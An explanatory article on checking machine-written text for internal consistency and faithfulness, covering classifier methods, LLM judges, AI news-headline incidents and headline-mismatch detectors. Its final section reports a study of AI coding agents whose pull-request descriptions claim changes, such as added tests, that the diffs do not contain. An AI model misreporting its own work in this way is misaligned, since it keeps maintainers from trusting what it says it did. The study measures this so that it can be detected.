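# Checking generated text for internal consistency, and why a consistent text can still be false

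## What a consistency check compares, with one short notice as the example

A consistency check compares the parts of a text to determine whether they can all be true together. It requires no knowledge of the world. Someone who has never visited a town can still spot that a council leaflet gives two dates for the same meeting, and so can a computer program.

Interest in consistency checks has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use these models to write more headlines, summaries, reports and descriptions of software changes than any editor could read. The sentences are equally fluent whether they are true or false, and researchers call the false or unsupported ones hallucinations. Comparing the sentences with each other requires only the text, while comparing each one with the world takes time and good sources.

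### Consistency, coherence, faithfulness and factuality

A consistency check compares claims. A claim is a single statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. Claims are consistent if they do not contradict each other. "The bridge closes on 1 March" and "The library opens at nine" are trivially consistent, because they are unrelated. To be coherent, claims must also support or explain one another. If "An inspection found cracks in the bridge" replaced the sentence about the library, the pair would be coherent, because cracks would explain the closure.

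Faithfulness is the agreement of a text with a given source, such as a headline with its article. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as faithful to a document if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. A claim fails this test if the document contradicts it or leaves it open, so faithfulness is stricter than consistency. Factuality is the agreement of a text with the world.

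Papers in this field use these terms differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a survey of the field, separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. Its faithfulness errors include disregarding the user's instruction, departing from the supplied text, and reasoning that contradicts itself. However, a text can contradict itself even when there is no source, so it is easier to treat self-contradiction as a failure of consistency. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses "inconsistent" for what the definitions above call unfaithful. It points out that a summary can be inconsistent in that sense and still accurate, if it adds a true fact that the document lacks.

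Whether a single claim is true is independent of whether it is consistent with the rest of the text. Suppose a bridge actually closes on 1 March and reopens on 1 June of the same year, and a notice gives the length of the closure in its headline and the dates in its body. The headline can be true or false, and in either case it can agree or disagree with the body.

| | The headline is true | The headline is false |
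|---|---|---|
| Headline and body are consistent | Headline: three months. Body: 1 March to 1 June. | Headline: six months. Body: 1 March to 1 September. |
| Headline and body are inconsistent | Headline: three months. Body: 1 March to 1 September. | Headline: six months. Body: 1 March to 1 June. |

A consistency check can't find the errors in the notice with a six-month headline and a September reopening, because both details are wrong but agree with each other. It will flag the notice with a three-month headline and a September reopening, even though its headline is true, because the two details conflict.

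### What a contradiction proves

Both of the inconsistent notices contain something false. If several claims cannot all be true, logic alone shows that at least one is false, but not which one. A checker that compares the parts finds the same mismatch in both notices, between a length of time and a pair of dates, yet the error is in the headline of one and the body of the other.

A set of claims is consistent when they are all true in some possible situation, which need not be the actual one. So showing that a text is consistent does not show that any of its claims are true.

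*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a concept from logic called a minimal unsatisfiable subset. This is a group of claims that cannot all be true, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Because removing any claim resolves the conflict, the conflict itself gives no reason to blame one claim over another. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as greater trust in one of the sources, and He and colleagues suggest weighting claims in this way. They warn that "consistency should not be equated with truth", and that automatically removing conflicting claims may suppress a correct minority report.

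An editor who checks a headline for faithfulness to its article will change the headline if the two disagree. By convention the article has authority, but it may be the one with the mistake.

Only a real contradiction proves that at least one of two sentences is false. A program's "contradiction" label is a prediction, and it can be wrong. For example, "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed" can both be true if they describe different days.

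### A notice goes through the checker

Consider an invented notice, which has a headline, a body of three sentences and a line about its purpose.

> Bridge closes for six months after inspection
>
> The bridge closes on 1 March. It reopens on 1 June. An inspection found cracks.
>
> The purpose of this notice is to tell residents how to claim compensation.

The last line is the notice's stated intent, which declares what the text is for or does. In this example, the two dates are correct and no inspection took place. The notice therefore has three faults: the headline gives twice the actual length of the closure, the promised advice on compensation is missing, and the inspection is made up.

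A classic checker first splits the text into claims. The headline contains two: that the bridge closes for six months and that an inspection took place. The body contains three, once the program has replaced "it" in the second sentence with "the bridge", a step researchers call decontextualisation.

There is little evidence that splitting sentences into their component facts makes the later steps more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model for checking claims against documents, splitting raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 75.3 to 75.6, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model from 74.7 to 73.3, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Si and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer systems and found changes just as small, for example from 86.1 to 85.9 for GPT-5.2. Splitting is useful because each claim gets its own score, so an editor can see which claims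 scored low and check those.

Next, the checker pairs the claims. Comparing the headline's two claims with the body's three takes six pairs. Comparing all five claims with one another would take ten.

The check then labels each pair, usually with labels from natural language inference, a task in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and classifies how they are related. Entailment means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Contradiction means that they cannot both be true. Every other pair is neutral. "An inspection found cracks" entails "An inspection took place", but the reverse does not hold, because an inspection can find nothing.

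People sometimes disagree on these labels. In *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection* (2024), annotators with journalism degrees marked whether each article supported, contradicted or was neutral towards its machine-written headline. The first two annotators disagreed on about a quarter of the examples. The best model trained on the resulting data reached about 74% accuracy.

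For each pair of claims, a classifier returns three probabilities, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Each cell below lists them in that order, with the body claim as premise and the headline claim as hypothesis. The figures are illustrative and don't come from a real system.

| Body claim | "The bridge closes for six months" | "An inspection took place" |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closes on 1 March | 0.10 / 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.96 / 0.01 |
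| The bridge reopens on 1 June | 0.06 / 0.88 / 0.06 | 0.02 / 0.97 / 0.01 |
| An inspection found cracks | 0.02 / 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

The checker has to combine the six sets of three probabilities into one score. The simpler of the two methods in *SummaC* uses only the entailment probabilities. For each headline claim, it keeps the highest probability in the column, on the reasoning that one supporting sentence is enough, and then averages these maxima. Here the maxima are 0.10 and 0.97, and their average is 0.535.

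Averaging can hide an unsupported sentence, especially in a long summary. In Laban and colleagues' worked example, the three sentences of a summary have maxima of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the score would be 0.985. In a summary with nine sentences at 0.98 and one at 0.04, the average would be 0.89, so the unsupported sentence would lower the score much less.

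The last step is to apply a threshold, which turns the score into a pass or a fail. Raising the threshold catches more bad texts but also fails more good ones. Laban and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a separate threshold for each dataset. *MiniCheck* used the midpoint, 0.5, because people who apply a checker to a new kind of text often have no labelled examples for choosing a threshold. The bridge notice passes at 0.5.

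### Why the six-month error slips through

The notice passes narrowly, and a threshold of 0.6 would have failed it. But any threshold that fails this notice would also fail one with the headline corrected to "three months". The classifier would return much the same figures for both headlines, because no single sentence of the body entails either one. "The bridge closes on 1 March" leaves the length of the closure open, and so does "The bridge reopens on 1 June".

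The contradiction figures do not reveal the error, because any two of the claims are consistent. A bridge that closes for six months can close on 1 March if it reopens in September, or reopen on 1 June if it closed the previous December. A bridge can also close on 1 March and reopen on 1 June. "Neutral" is therefore the correct label for every pair. The conflict appears only when a reader uses both dates to work out the length of the closure, which is three months rather than six. The three claims together form a minimal unsatisfiable subset.

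Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give an example of the same form: a train arrives at eight or at nine, it does not arrive at eight, and it does not arrive at nine. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a set of claims can be any larger size and still be consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole. One of their constructions can be described with a row of lamps, each on or off, in place of logical variables. For every two neighbours there is a claim that they match or a claim that they differ, and a final claim that the first lamp matches the last. The set is consistent exactly when the number of "differ" claims is even. Changing any one claim from "match" to "differ" therefore changes whether the set is consistent, so a checker that skips a single claim can do no better than guess.

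Comparing pairs can also produce false alarms, which in practice may be the worse weakness. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n claims, so five claims give 10 pairs and thirty give 435. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of consistent pairs and that its mistakes are independent. A consistent text of five claims then has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, and for thirty claims a false alarm is practically certain.

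Song and colleagues found both weaknesses in experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the model sets of statements, either two statements at a time or all at once, and measured macro-F1, a score that averages performance over consistent and inconsistent sets. On sentences built from logical rules, where some conflicts arise only among three statements together, the model scored 0.49 when checking pairs and 0.71 when checking whole sets. On sets of questions and answers, the gap was wider, at 0.57 against 0.93. Missed three-way conflicts cannot explain that gap, because every inconsistent set there contained two answers that directly contradicted each other. Pairwise comparison tended to label sets inconsistent even when they were consistent.

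### From sentence pairs to whole texts

Checks compared single sentences because the entailment classifiers of the time could do little else. They were trained on short sentence pairs and failed on whole documents. In the example from *SummaC*, a classifier given the whole document and summary at once assigned a probability of 0.91 that the document entailed the summary, although one summary sentence had no support. The same classifier found the unsupported sentence when it compared the texts sentence by sentence.

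On six datasets of news summaries, the better of the two *SummaC* methods reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, five points above earlier work. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad texts, so guessing gives 50%.) This method learns to weigh the whole distribution of entailment scores for each summary sentence, rather than keeping only the highest. Laban and colleagues recognized the difficulty with facts that a summary combines from several sentences, so they also tried splitting the document into two-sentence blocks, which raised the average only slightly, to 74.7%. Such blocks would put both dates of the bridge notice into one premise, but only because the dates happen to be in adjacent sentences.

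*MiniCheck* addressed the problem through the training data. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, then a document containing both and a second document with one of them left out. To accept the fact on the first document and reject it on the second, a model has to combine sentences, as it must to check the six-month headline, though it may still be unable to count the months between two dates. The best version had 770 million parameters, small for a language model, and scored 74.7 in balanced accuracy on ten datasets of mostly machine-written claims, against 75.3 for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with this model and 107 dollars with GPT-4. The model's only labels are supported and unsupported, so an editor can't tell from them whether a headline contradicts the article or merely goes beyond it.

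In 2025 and 2026, the common method is to use a language model as a judge. The checker gives a general model the text, any source and an instruction, and the model returns a verdict, often with reasons. The model can take in the whole bridge notice at once instead of going pair by pair, work out that 1 March to 1 June is three months, and name the sentences that clash. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, ask for such a list of sentences when they look for contradictions in longer documents.

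*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, reports that model judges answering a yes-or-no question about factual consistency agree with human labels at 0.77 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It calls the task "largely saturated" for leading models. Agreement was lower in an example from everyday use. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, with GPT-5.4 and human raters both marking its answers from 0 to 2. Their average marks for keeping to the retrieved documents differed by only 0.035, but they often disagreed about individual answers, and kappa was 0.40. For correctness, GPT-5.4's average mark was 0.202 higher than the humans', and kappa was 0.14.

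Detecting a conflict is also easier than repairing the text. He et al. gave models sets of about thirty claims containing planted contradictions and asked for the largest consistent selection. On claims drawn from Wikipedia revisions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims worth keeping when it had to give a single answer. When a program asked it a series of smaller questions, narrowing each conflict down to a few claims before deleting anything, it kept 97%. On a second dataset, the single question did slightly better than the series, 98% against 96%. The procedure seems to matter most where the conflicting claims differ in small details.

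Small trained checkers remain in use where volume and price matter. An 8-billion-parameter model by Si and colleagues averages 86.4 on twelve faithfulness tasks, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model. Checking 1,200 examples costs about 10 cents with the small model and 15 dollars with GPT-5.2. The small model also explains each verdict, and its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right label.

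Entailment classifiers are also still in use. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) arranged one classifier's outputs in a graph that links claims to evidence. On answers written from retrieved passages, this method found as many errors as a language-model judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source, it performed only slightly better than chance.

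### The missing advice on compensation

None of these methods, when used to test for contradiction, detects the problem with the purpose line. The correct label for "to tell residents how to claim compensation" paired with any sentence of the body is neutral. For example, a notice can announce a closure on 1 March and also explain how to claim compensation. The problem is that this notice never gives the explanation, and it contains no sentence stating that the explanation is missing.

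To check stated intent, the checker therefore has to test whether the text fulfils it. This means first listing what a text with this purpose should contain, then looking for each item in the body. For the bridge notice, the list might include who can claim, for which losses, where to send the form and by what date, none of which the body covers.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much the direction of the check matters, using answers to questions instead of notices. Some judges split the answer into claims and checked each against a reference answer. Others split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part. When answers gave only half of the reference's content, judges that started from the answer recognised the gap in 56% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6 and 16% with GPT-4.1. Starting from the reference,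 the same models recognised it in 95% and 87%. Every claim in a half-complete answer may be correct, and a judge that checks those claims one by one never comes across the missing ones.

These numbers may not apply to notices, for two reasons. First, Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting lists in half, which is close to what the successful method detects. Second, Zhang's judges received a reference, whereas a purpose line supplies only a topic. The checker therefore has to decide which items such a notice should contain, and two checkers may list different ones. Fulfilment, like consistency, also doesn't show that a notice is true. A notice could pass with an invented office, form and deadline.

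### The inspection that never happened

No step catches the remaining fault, which is that the inspection was invented. The headline claim that an inspection took place has the strongest support in the table, 0.97, because the body repeats the invention in more detail. No other claim conflicts with it, and the check on the purpose line doesn't cover it. Even if a language model reads the whole notice at once and adds up the dates correctly, the notice gives it no more evidence of whether the inspection happened than it gave the sentence-by-sentence classifier.

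The false claim helps the notice pass the check. Deleting "An inspection found cracks" from the body, but keeping the headline, lowers the highest figure in the second column from 0.97 to 0.03 and the average from 0.535 to 0.065, and the notice fails. It does worse with one fewer falsehood because the headline now mentions an inspection that nothing in the body supports. The cracks are also the only reason given for the closure, so the false claim makes the notice coherent.

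Kumar and colleagues measured something close to this on real machine-written answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. A judge given the answers without their source passages found 65% of the marked errors. Adding a detector for contradictions within each answer lowered that share to 30%, but also reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. Their explanation is that the errors contradicted the source, but the answers were still internally consistent.

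Judges were much more accurate when they had the source document. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, three judges with very different prices scored between 0.565 and 0.587 in balanced accuracy when given only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when also given the document.

Even that remedy won't work for the bridge notice if the body is the only source. The headline matches what the body says about the inspection, but the inspection never happened. Alansari and Luqman write that methods based on self-consistency need no outside evidence but have difficulty detecting subtle factual errors. An invented inspection is not a subtle error, yet a checker still needs external evidence to catch it. External evidence is evidence about a claim that comes from neither the text nor the model that wrote it, such as the bridge engineer's log for the weeks before 1 March.

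## AI-written headlines that contradict the article

In December 2024, some iPhones showed a news alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. About a year later, Google's Discover feed, which recommends stories to smartphone users, began to show headlines that Google's AI had written for other companies' articles. One headline said the United States had reversed its ban on foreign drones, but the article below it reported the opposite.

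In these cases, a checker can use the article as external evidence because it comes from a newsroom, not from the system that wrote the headline. A checker had no such evidence for the bridge notice.

### Apple's notification summaries

The line about Mangione came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that had reached British phones that same week, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. One feature groups notifications and condenses them into a single summary, using only the alerts and not the articles behind them. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, understood that a small Apple model with about 3 billion parameters did this on the phone. He also noted that the feature had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, into "Netanyahu arrested".

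Comparing each summary with its alert would probably have caught both errors, provided the checker tested whether the alert supported the summary and not only whether it contradicted it. A warrant neither entails an arrest nor rules one out, so the correct label is neutral, and a checker that looks only for contradictions would accept "Netanyahu arrested". Likewise, an alert about Mangione that doesn't mention a suicide attempt neither supports nor contradicts a summary that reports one.

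The BBC summary had two other parts, about a Syrian mother and a police raid in South Korea, and TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself* reports that both were accurate. A checker that averages its scores could have passed the summary despite the false part, so a summary of unrelated stories is better judged by its lowest score.

A summary under a news organisation's name also presents the event as something the organisation reported. Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, considers false attribution the worse fault, because credible outlets were blamed for the software's errors. His examples include a report wrongly attributed to the BBC that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final that nobody had yet played, and one wrongly attributed to the Washington Post that Pete Hegseth had lost his job. Reading the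 Post's alert is enough to check whether the alert reported this, but not whether Hegseth had lost his job.

Apple suspended the news summaries in January 2025 and later restored them with a warning in red. By August 2026, Pearl writes, the company was reportedly negotiating multiyear deals to feed publishers' reporting into Siri. iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) lists the Associated Press and the BBC among the partners and says the answers will link to the original stories, but it calls the improvement unproven. Readers will be able to use the links to compare the answers with the stories. Access to good reporting is not enough to prevent errors, because in 2024 the software had the BBC's own words and introduced the error when it shortened them.

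### Google's headlines in Discover and Search

Google's early tests in Discover produced headlines that were shorter than the originals and sometimes false. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect console prices for Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* reports that Google's version was "Steam Machine price revealed". 9to5Google had explained that Qi2 25W, a faster wireless charging standard, rarely makes much difference, but the AI headline was "Qi2 slows older Pixels". The notice that AI had generated the text was hidden under a "See more" button.

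In January 2026 Google told the technology site The Verge that its AI-written headlines were no longer an experiment but a feature, because they did well on user satisfaction. Hollister (2026), in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*, showed the drone headline above a story by the magazine PCMag and stated that PCMag had not written the headline.

Google's system had a larger input than Apple's. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) explains that Google writes these headlines for "trending topics", which several outlets have covered, and that its system draws on the coverage as a whole. The card in the feed shows up to three outlets' icons and a count such as "+11". Its large picture comes from the first outlet and links to that outlet's story. The headline therefore looks like it belongs to one article, although the system may have written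 it from a dozen.

Checking the drone headline against the PCMag article alone would have exposed the error, because the two contradict each other. Checking it against the whole group of linked articles might have missed it. If the checker accepts a headline as soon as one sentence supports it, the rule Laban and colleagues used for summaries, a dozen articles give a false headline many more chances to match a sentence that a classifier mistakes for support. It would be safer to compare the headline with each linked article separately and reject it if any of them contradicts it.

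In March 2026 The Verge found that Google was also rewriting headlines in its search results. A Verge article about Microsoft rebranding its Copilot assistant appeared there as "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". According to *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), Google said the title was part of a test meant to match titles more closely to what people search for. Google also said a language model had written it from text on the article's page, which means the system in Search had access to the article itself.

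One of the rewrites would pass any test for contradiction. A Verge writer had tried an AI tool advertised for cheating "on everything" and reported in the headline that it had not helped with anything. Google cut the headline to the tool's description, which removed the criticism (heise online, *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*, 2026). The Verge complained that it now seemed to endorse a product it does not recommend (quoted in Gruber, 2026). A product description on its own is not a claim, so no sentence in the review can contradict it. To catch this, a checker has to start from the article's main point and check whether the headline conveys it, as with the missing advice on compensation.

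Google called the search test "small" and "narrow", and in April it told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out, though it would run similar experiments. Its plans for Discover go further. *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes October job listings for teams that will generate content for the feed. In November, *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) reported on an internal roadmap for a feed that could inform people of events nobody has written about, so a checker would have no article to compare those items with.

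### Detectors trained on artificial mismatches

Researchers were building detectors for mismatched headlines years before these incidents, at first for headlines written by people. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, asked entrants to classify whether the body of an article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed it or was unrelated to it. According to Yoon, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Incongruity Between News Headline and Body Text*, the organisers made 50,000 pairs from only 1,683 articles, so each body appears about thirty times on average. They produced many of the unrelated pairs by swapping headlines between articles.

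A headline swapped in from another article is easy to spot because it usually shares few names or other words with the body. Yoon and colleagues reduced the task to separating unrelated headline-body pairs from all the others. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was right 93% of the time using hand-designed features such as the similarity of the two texts' wording. The best neural network on its own reached 84%. Yoon and colleagues suspect that the networks had too little variety to learn from because the data repeated the same article bodies.

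To get more variety, Yoon and colleagues collected over four million articles published in South Korea and built a training set of 1.7 million pairs. That was too many to label by hand, so a program created the mismatches. It copied one or more paragraphs from one article into the body of another, keeping the insertion below half of the total length and leaving the headline unchanged. Articles without insertions counted as matching, although some must already have had misleading headlines. To limit such mislabeling, the team screened out articles with typical advertising phrases and had people read a random sample of 1,000.

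The average article had about eight paragraphs and 519 words, which was long for the neural networks of 2018. In the paper's "independent paragraph method", the detector compares the headline with each paragraph separately and gives each paragraph a mismatch score. The highest score becomes the article's score.

This rule fails an article if even one paragraph doesn't match the headline, whereas *SummaC* passes a claim if a single sentence supports it. The stricter rule works well for contradictions, because an article may contradict its headline in only one paragraph. But it can also fail an article that has nothing wrong with it, since background material, such as a paragraph on the history of drone regulation, may have little to do with the headline.

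Most of the detectors improved with the paragraph method. A simple convolutional network's accuracy rose from 81% to 87%. The best model reads words first and then paragraphs, giving more weight to those that matter for the headline. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.5%, but its AUROC rose from 0.959 to 0.977. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random mismatched pair above a random matching one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

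Yoon and colleagues also ran a harder test on real news. They gathered 232,261 new articles from early 2018 and read a random sample, but found too few misleading headlines to measure anything. They then read only the articles that the model scored as most suspicious. All of the top 25 had misleading headlines, and so did 82% of the top 250. That is accurate enough to give an editor a list of articles to check. But those 250 articles are about 0.1% of the collection, and the test doesn't show how many of the lower-ranked articles had misleading headlines.

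Artificial mismatches are easier to detect because they change the subject. An inserted paragraph brings in other people, places and vocabulary, so a detector can find it without interpreting the headline, and might even find it just by comparing it with the surrounding paragraphs. A headline generator usually keeps the subject and the names but gets the relation between them wrong, for example by reporting an arrest when the article mentions only a warrant.

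XGBoost's results fit this explanation. It scored 93% on the swapped headlines and 68% on whole articles with inserted paragraphs. In a later experiment at Google, it scored 60% on headlines from a real generator, below the 69% it would have scored by calling every headline supported. The drop is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the features and the proportions of bad headlines differed between the three tests.

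### ExHalder: entailment data and written explanations

*Why is this misleading?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Google experiment and introduces a detector named ExHalder. Its opening example is an article about Cambridge University moving its lectures online until summer 2021. A generator gave the article the headline "Cambridge university to stop online lectures". Almost every word of the headline fits the article, but its meaning is the opposite.

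Shen and colleagues collected 6,270 pairs of an article and a machine-written headline. Three people with journalism degrees rated each pair, and the majority judged 1,934 headlines unsupported and 4,336 supported. For 2,074 pairs, a rater also wrote a comment.

Six thousand examples are few for training a large model, so ExHalder is first trained on natural language inference. Public datasets for this task contain hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs, and two of them include explanations written by people. One example pairs the premise that a man in a beige jacket carries a water jug and pushes a food cart with the hypothesis "A man pushes a cart". Shen and colleagues substitute the premise for the article and the hypothesis for the headline, so that they can train the model to judge whether one text supports another before training it on news.

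ExHalder has three parts, all built on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters:

- The reasoning classifier reads the article and headline and writes a label followed by an explanation.
- The hinted classifier reads the article, the headline and an explanation, and returns only a label.
- The explainer reads the article, the headline and the correct label, and writes an explanation for that label.

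The explainer runs only during training. After the first round of training on the inference data, it writes several more explanations for each example, because people can express the same reason in many ways. The two classifiers then continue training on the enlarged set. Accuracy was highest with three or four extra explanations per example and fell with more, probably because the quality of the explanations fell too. After this, all the parts can train on the labelled headlines.

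For a new headline, ExHalder's reasoning classifier produces a label and an explanation. The hinted classifier then classifies the headline with that explanation as an additional input, and ExHalder averages the two classifiers' probabilities.

A T5 model trained with entailment data and explanations reached 84.5% accuracy on 731 test pairs. It was right about 83% of the headlines it flagged, and it found 67% of the bad ones. The same model trained on the headlines without the entailment data or explanations reached 82.4% accuracy, was right about 76% of the headlines it flagged, and also found 67% of the bad ones. The additions made the flags more reliable, but both versions missed a third of the bad headlines.

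ExHalder's flags may also be less reliable in use than in the test. The published figures imply that about a third of the test headlines were bad and that ExHalder wrongly flagged about 7% of the good ones. If a news service produced 10,000 headlines and 100 were bad, ExHalder would, at the same rates, catch 67 of the bad ones and wrongly flag about 690 good ones, so only about one in eleven flagged headlines would be bad.

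That makes the real error rate of AI headlines important. Shen and colleagues describe unsupported headlines as infrequent, so the 31% in their dataset is a poor estimate of that rate. CJR cites a New York Times finding from April 2026 that one in ten of Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results, was incorrect. But answering questions is harder than condensing a given text into a headline.

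The explanations are useful when they point to something an editor can verify. For a headline about wrestling results from 2019 over an article from 2021, ExHalder's explanation was "conflicting dates - 2021 vs 2019." ExHalder also flagged a headline about SpaceX delaying the launch of its Starlink satellites, which the raters had wrongly accepted. The article was about delaying Starlink's sale of shares to the public.

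An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Another headline announced a lockdown at 16 hotspots in the Indian city of Thane until 31 March. ExHalder rejected the headline because it found no support for the date. Shen and colleagues count this as a mistake, since the raters had accepted the headline and the article does mention the end of March. But the article's own title includes the words "U-turn on lockdown in 16 hotspots", and according to its text, the city had replaced the plan with restrictions on single floors or wings of buildings. So ExHalder seems to have been right to reject the headline, and the raters wrong to accept it, though ExHalder's objection to the date was mistaken.

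The explainer has a similar weakness. For a headline about a suicide in a television drama, its explanation said that the character was in a car crash "so he doesn't take his own life", which does not follow. Shen and colleagues propose that a future version should also require the article and headline to entail the explanation. They leave headlines that summarise several articles, as in Google's trending topics, for future work.

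### Naming the error

An editor who sees a headline labeled "unsupported" knows that it needs work but not what to change. *Multilingual Fine-Grained News Headline Hallucination Detection*, the 2024 successor to ExHalder, therefore classifies headlines by the kind of error. Its dataset has 11,469 article-headline pairs in English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and annotators could choose among seven kinds of error. The examples below come from the paper, with the articles paraphrased.

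| Kind of error | Machine-written headline | The article |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: extra information | Meghan McCain criticizes vaccine | She faced criticism for remarks on the vaccine rollout; her view of the vaccine is unclear |
| Neutral: missing information | Comcast to increase internet fees | Only heavy users will pay more |
| Neutral: off topic | Meghan Markle holds Archie in South Africa | She visited a girls' club |
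| Neutral: other | School closings in danville | A school in Jackson County is closing, with no mention of Danville |
| Contradiction: opinion as fact | Apple to launch with iPad Air | A new iPad Air is a rumour |
| Contradiction: wrong number | Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos sells $1.9 billion in shares | The shares were worth $3.1 billion |
| Contradiction: other | Auburn loss to Tulane | Auburn won 24–6 |

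Google's rewrite of the review fits the category for missing information, and a test for contradiction would miss it. The category for opinions does not belong in the contradiction half of the table, at least by the definitions used here. An article reporting a rumour that Apple will launch a tablet does not contradict a headline announcing the launch, because both can be true. The headline goes beyond the article, just as "Netanyahu arrested" goes beyond a warrant. A checker that uses the strict definition and one trained on these labels would label such headlines differently.

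About a fifth of the faulty headlines had more than one kind of error, so the detector has to return a set of labels. The best model scored 67.5 out of 100 on a measure of overlap between its labels and the annotators'. After learning the detailed labels, it was about as accurate at choosing among the three broad ones as a version trained only on those, scoring 0.3 points higher.

In 2024, general language models given only a few examples did worse than trained checkers. GPT-4 chose the right broad label 66% of the time, against 74% for the best trained checker. Google's PaLM 2 was right on about 80% of the English headlines but on little more than half of the Spanish and German ones. These models are now old, and the results of Si and colleagues suggest that the general gap between large models and trained checkers has since closed, but they don't show whether the gap between languages has.

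Both Google datasets are also limited because nearly all their headlines come from one generator, a 2020 system called NHNet. The 2024 team tested their detector on 25 headlines from PaLM 2 and GPT-4, written to contain the same kinds of error, and it got 64% right. That sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but a detector trained on one generator's mistakes may well miss another's.

### When the article is wrong

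All these detectors test whether the article supports the headline. That would have been enough to catch the false headline in the drone case, because PCMag had the story right. If PCMag had mistakenly reported that the ban had ended, "US reverses foreign drone ban" would have been faithful to the article and passed, while a correct headline saying the ban was still in force would have failed.

More training data of the same sort would not help. The raters judged each headline against its article, so they labeled a false headline "supported" when the article made the same false claim. A detector trained on these labels learns to accept such headlines.

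If a statement in the article entails the headline, the headline is at least as likely to be true as the statement. If the statement contradicts the headline, they cannot both be true, so the headline's probability is at most one minus the statement's. When the statement is 95% likely to be true, a headline it entails is at least 95% likely to be true, and a headline it contradicts is at most 5% likely. When the statement is only 50% likely to be true, both bounds are 50%, so a checker that identifies every entailment and contradiction correctly could still reject a headline that is as likely to be true as the one it accepts.

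## Stated intent: what coding agents say they changed, and what they changed

A news article may be wrong, but software allows a firmer check, at least for statements about which code someone changed, because the change itself is recorded.

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit finished work with little supervision. They often submit it as a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code that a maintainer can accept ("merge") or turn down. A pull request includes a diff, which lists every line added or removed, and a stated intent, which consists of a title and a description of what the change does and why.

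Software computes the diff by comparing the files before and after, so an agent can't list an edit there that it never made. The diff also includes every change, so if a description lists new tests and the diff has no test file, the tests are missing. A checker of the bridge notice had no such record and had to guess what advice on compensation should contain. The diff shows only what changed, and whether the change fixes a bug depends on how the program behaves when it runs.

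*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents with the code changes in them. The pull requests all came from public projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") and were closed, so their outcomes were known.

### Scoring a pull request

Each pull request gets a similarity score between 0 and 1:

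score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of changed code. The file-type part checks whether the agent edited the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. The task-type part compares the description's wording with the pull request's label, such as "bug fix" or "feature". The file-type part has the most weight because Gong and colleagues consider file types the most concrete evidence of a mismatch.

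Suppose an agent submits a change described as "Add retries and tests to the payment client", but the diff changes only the client and adds no tests. The paper describes the three parts without formulas, so the values below are invented.

| Part | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: the description is about as long as the change warrants | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| File type: the test file is missing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
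| Task type: the wording fits the label "feature" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Score | | | 0.59 |

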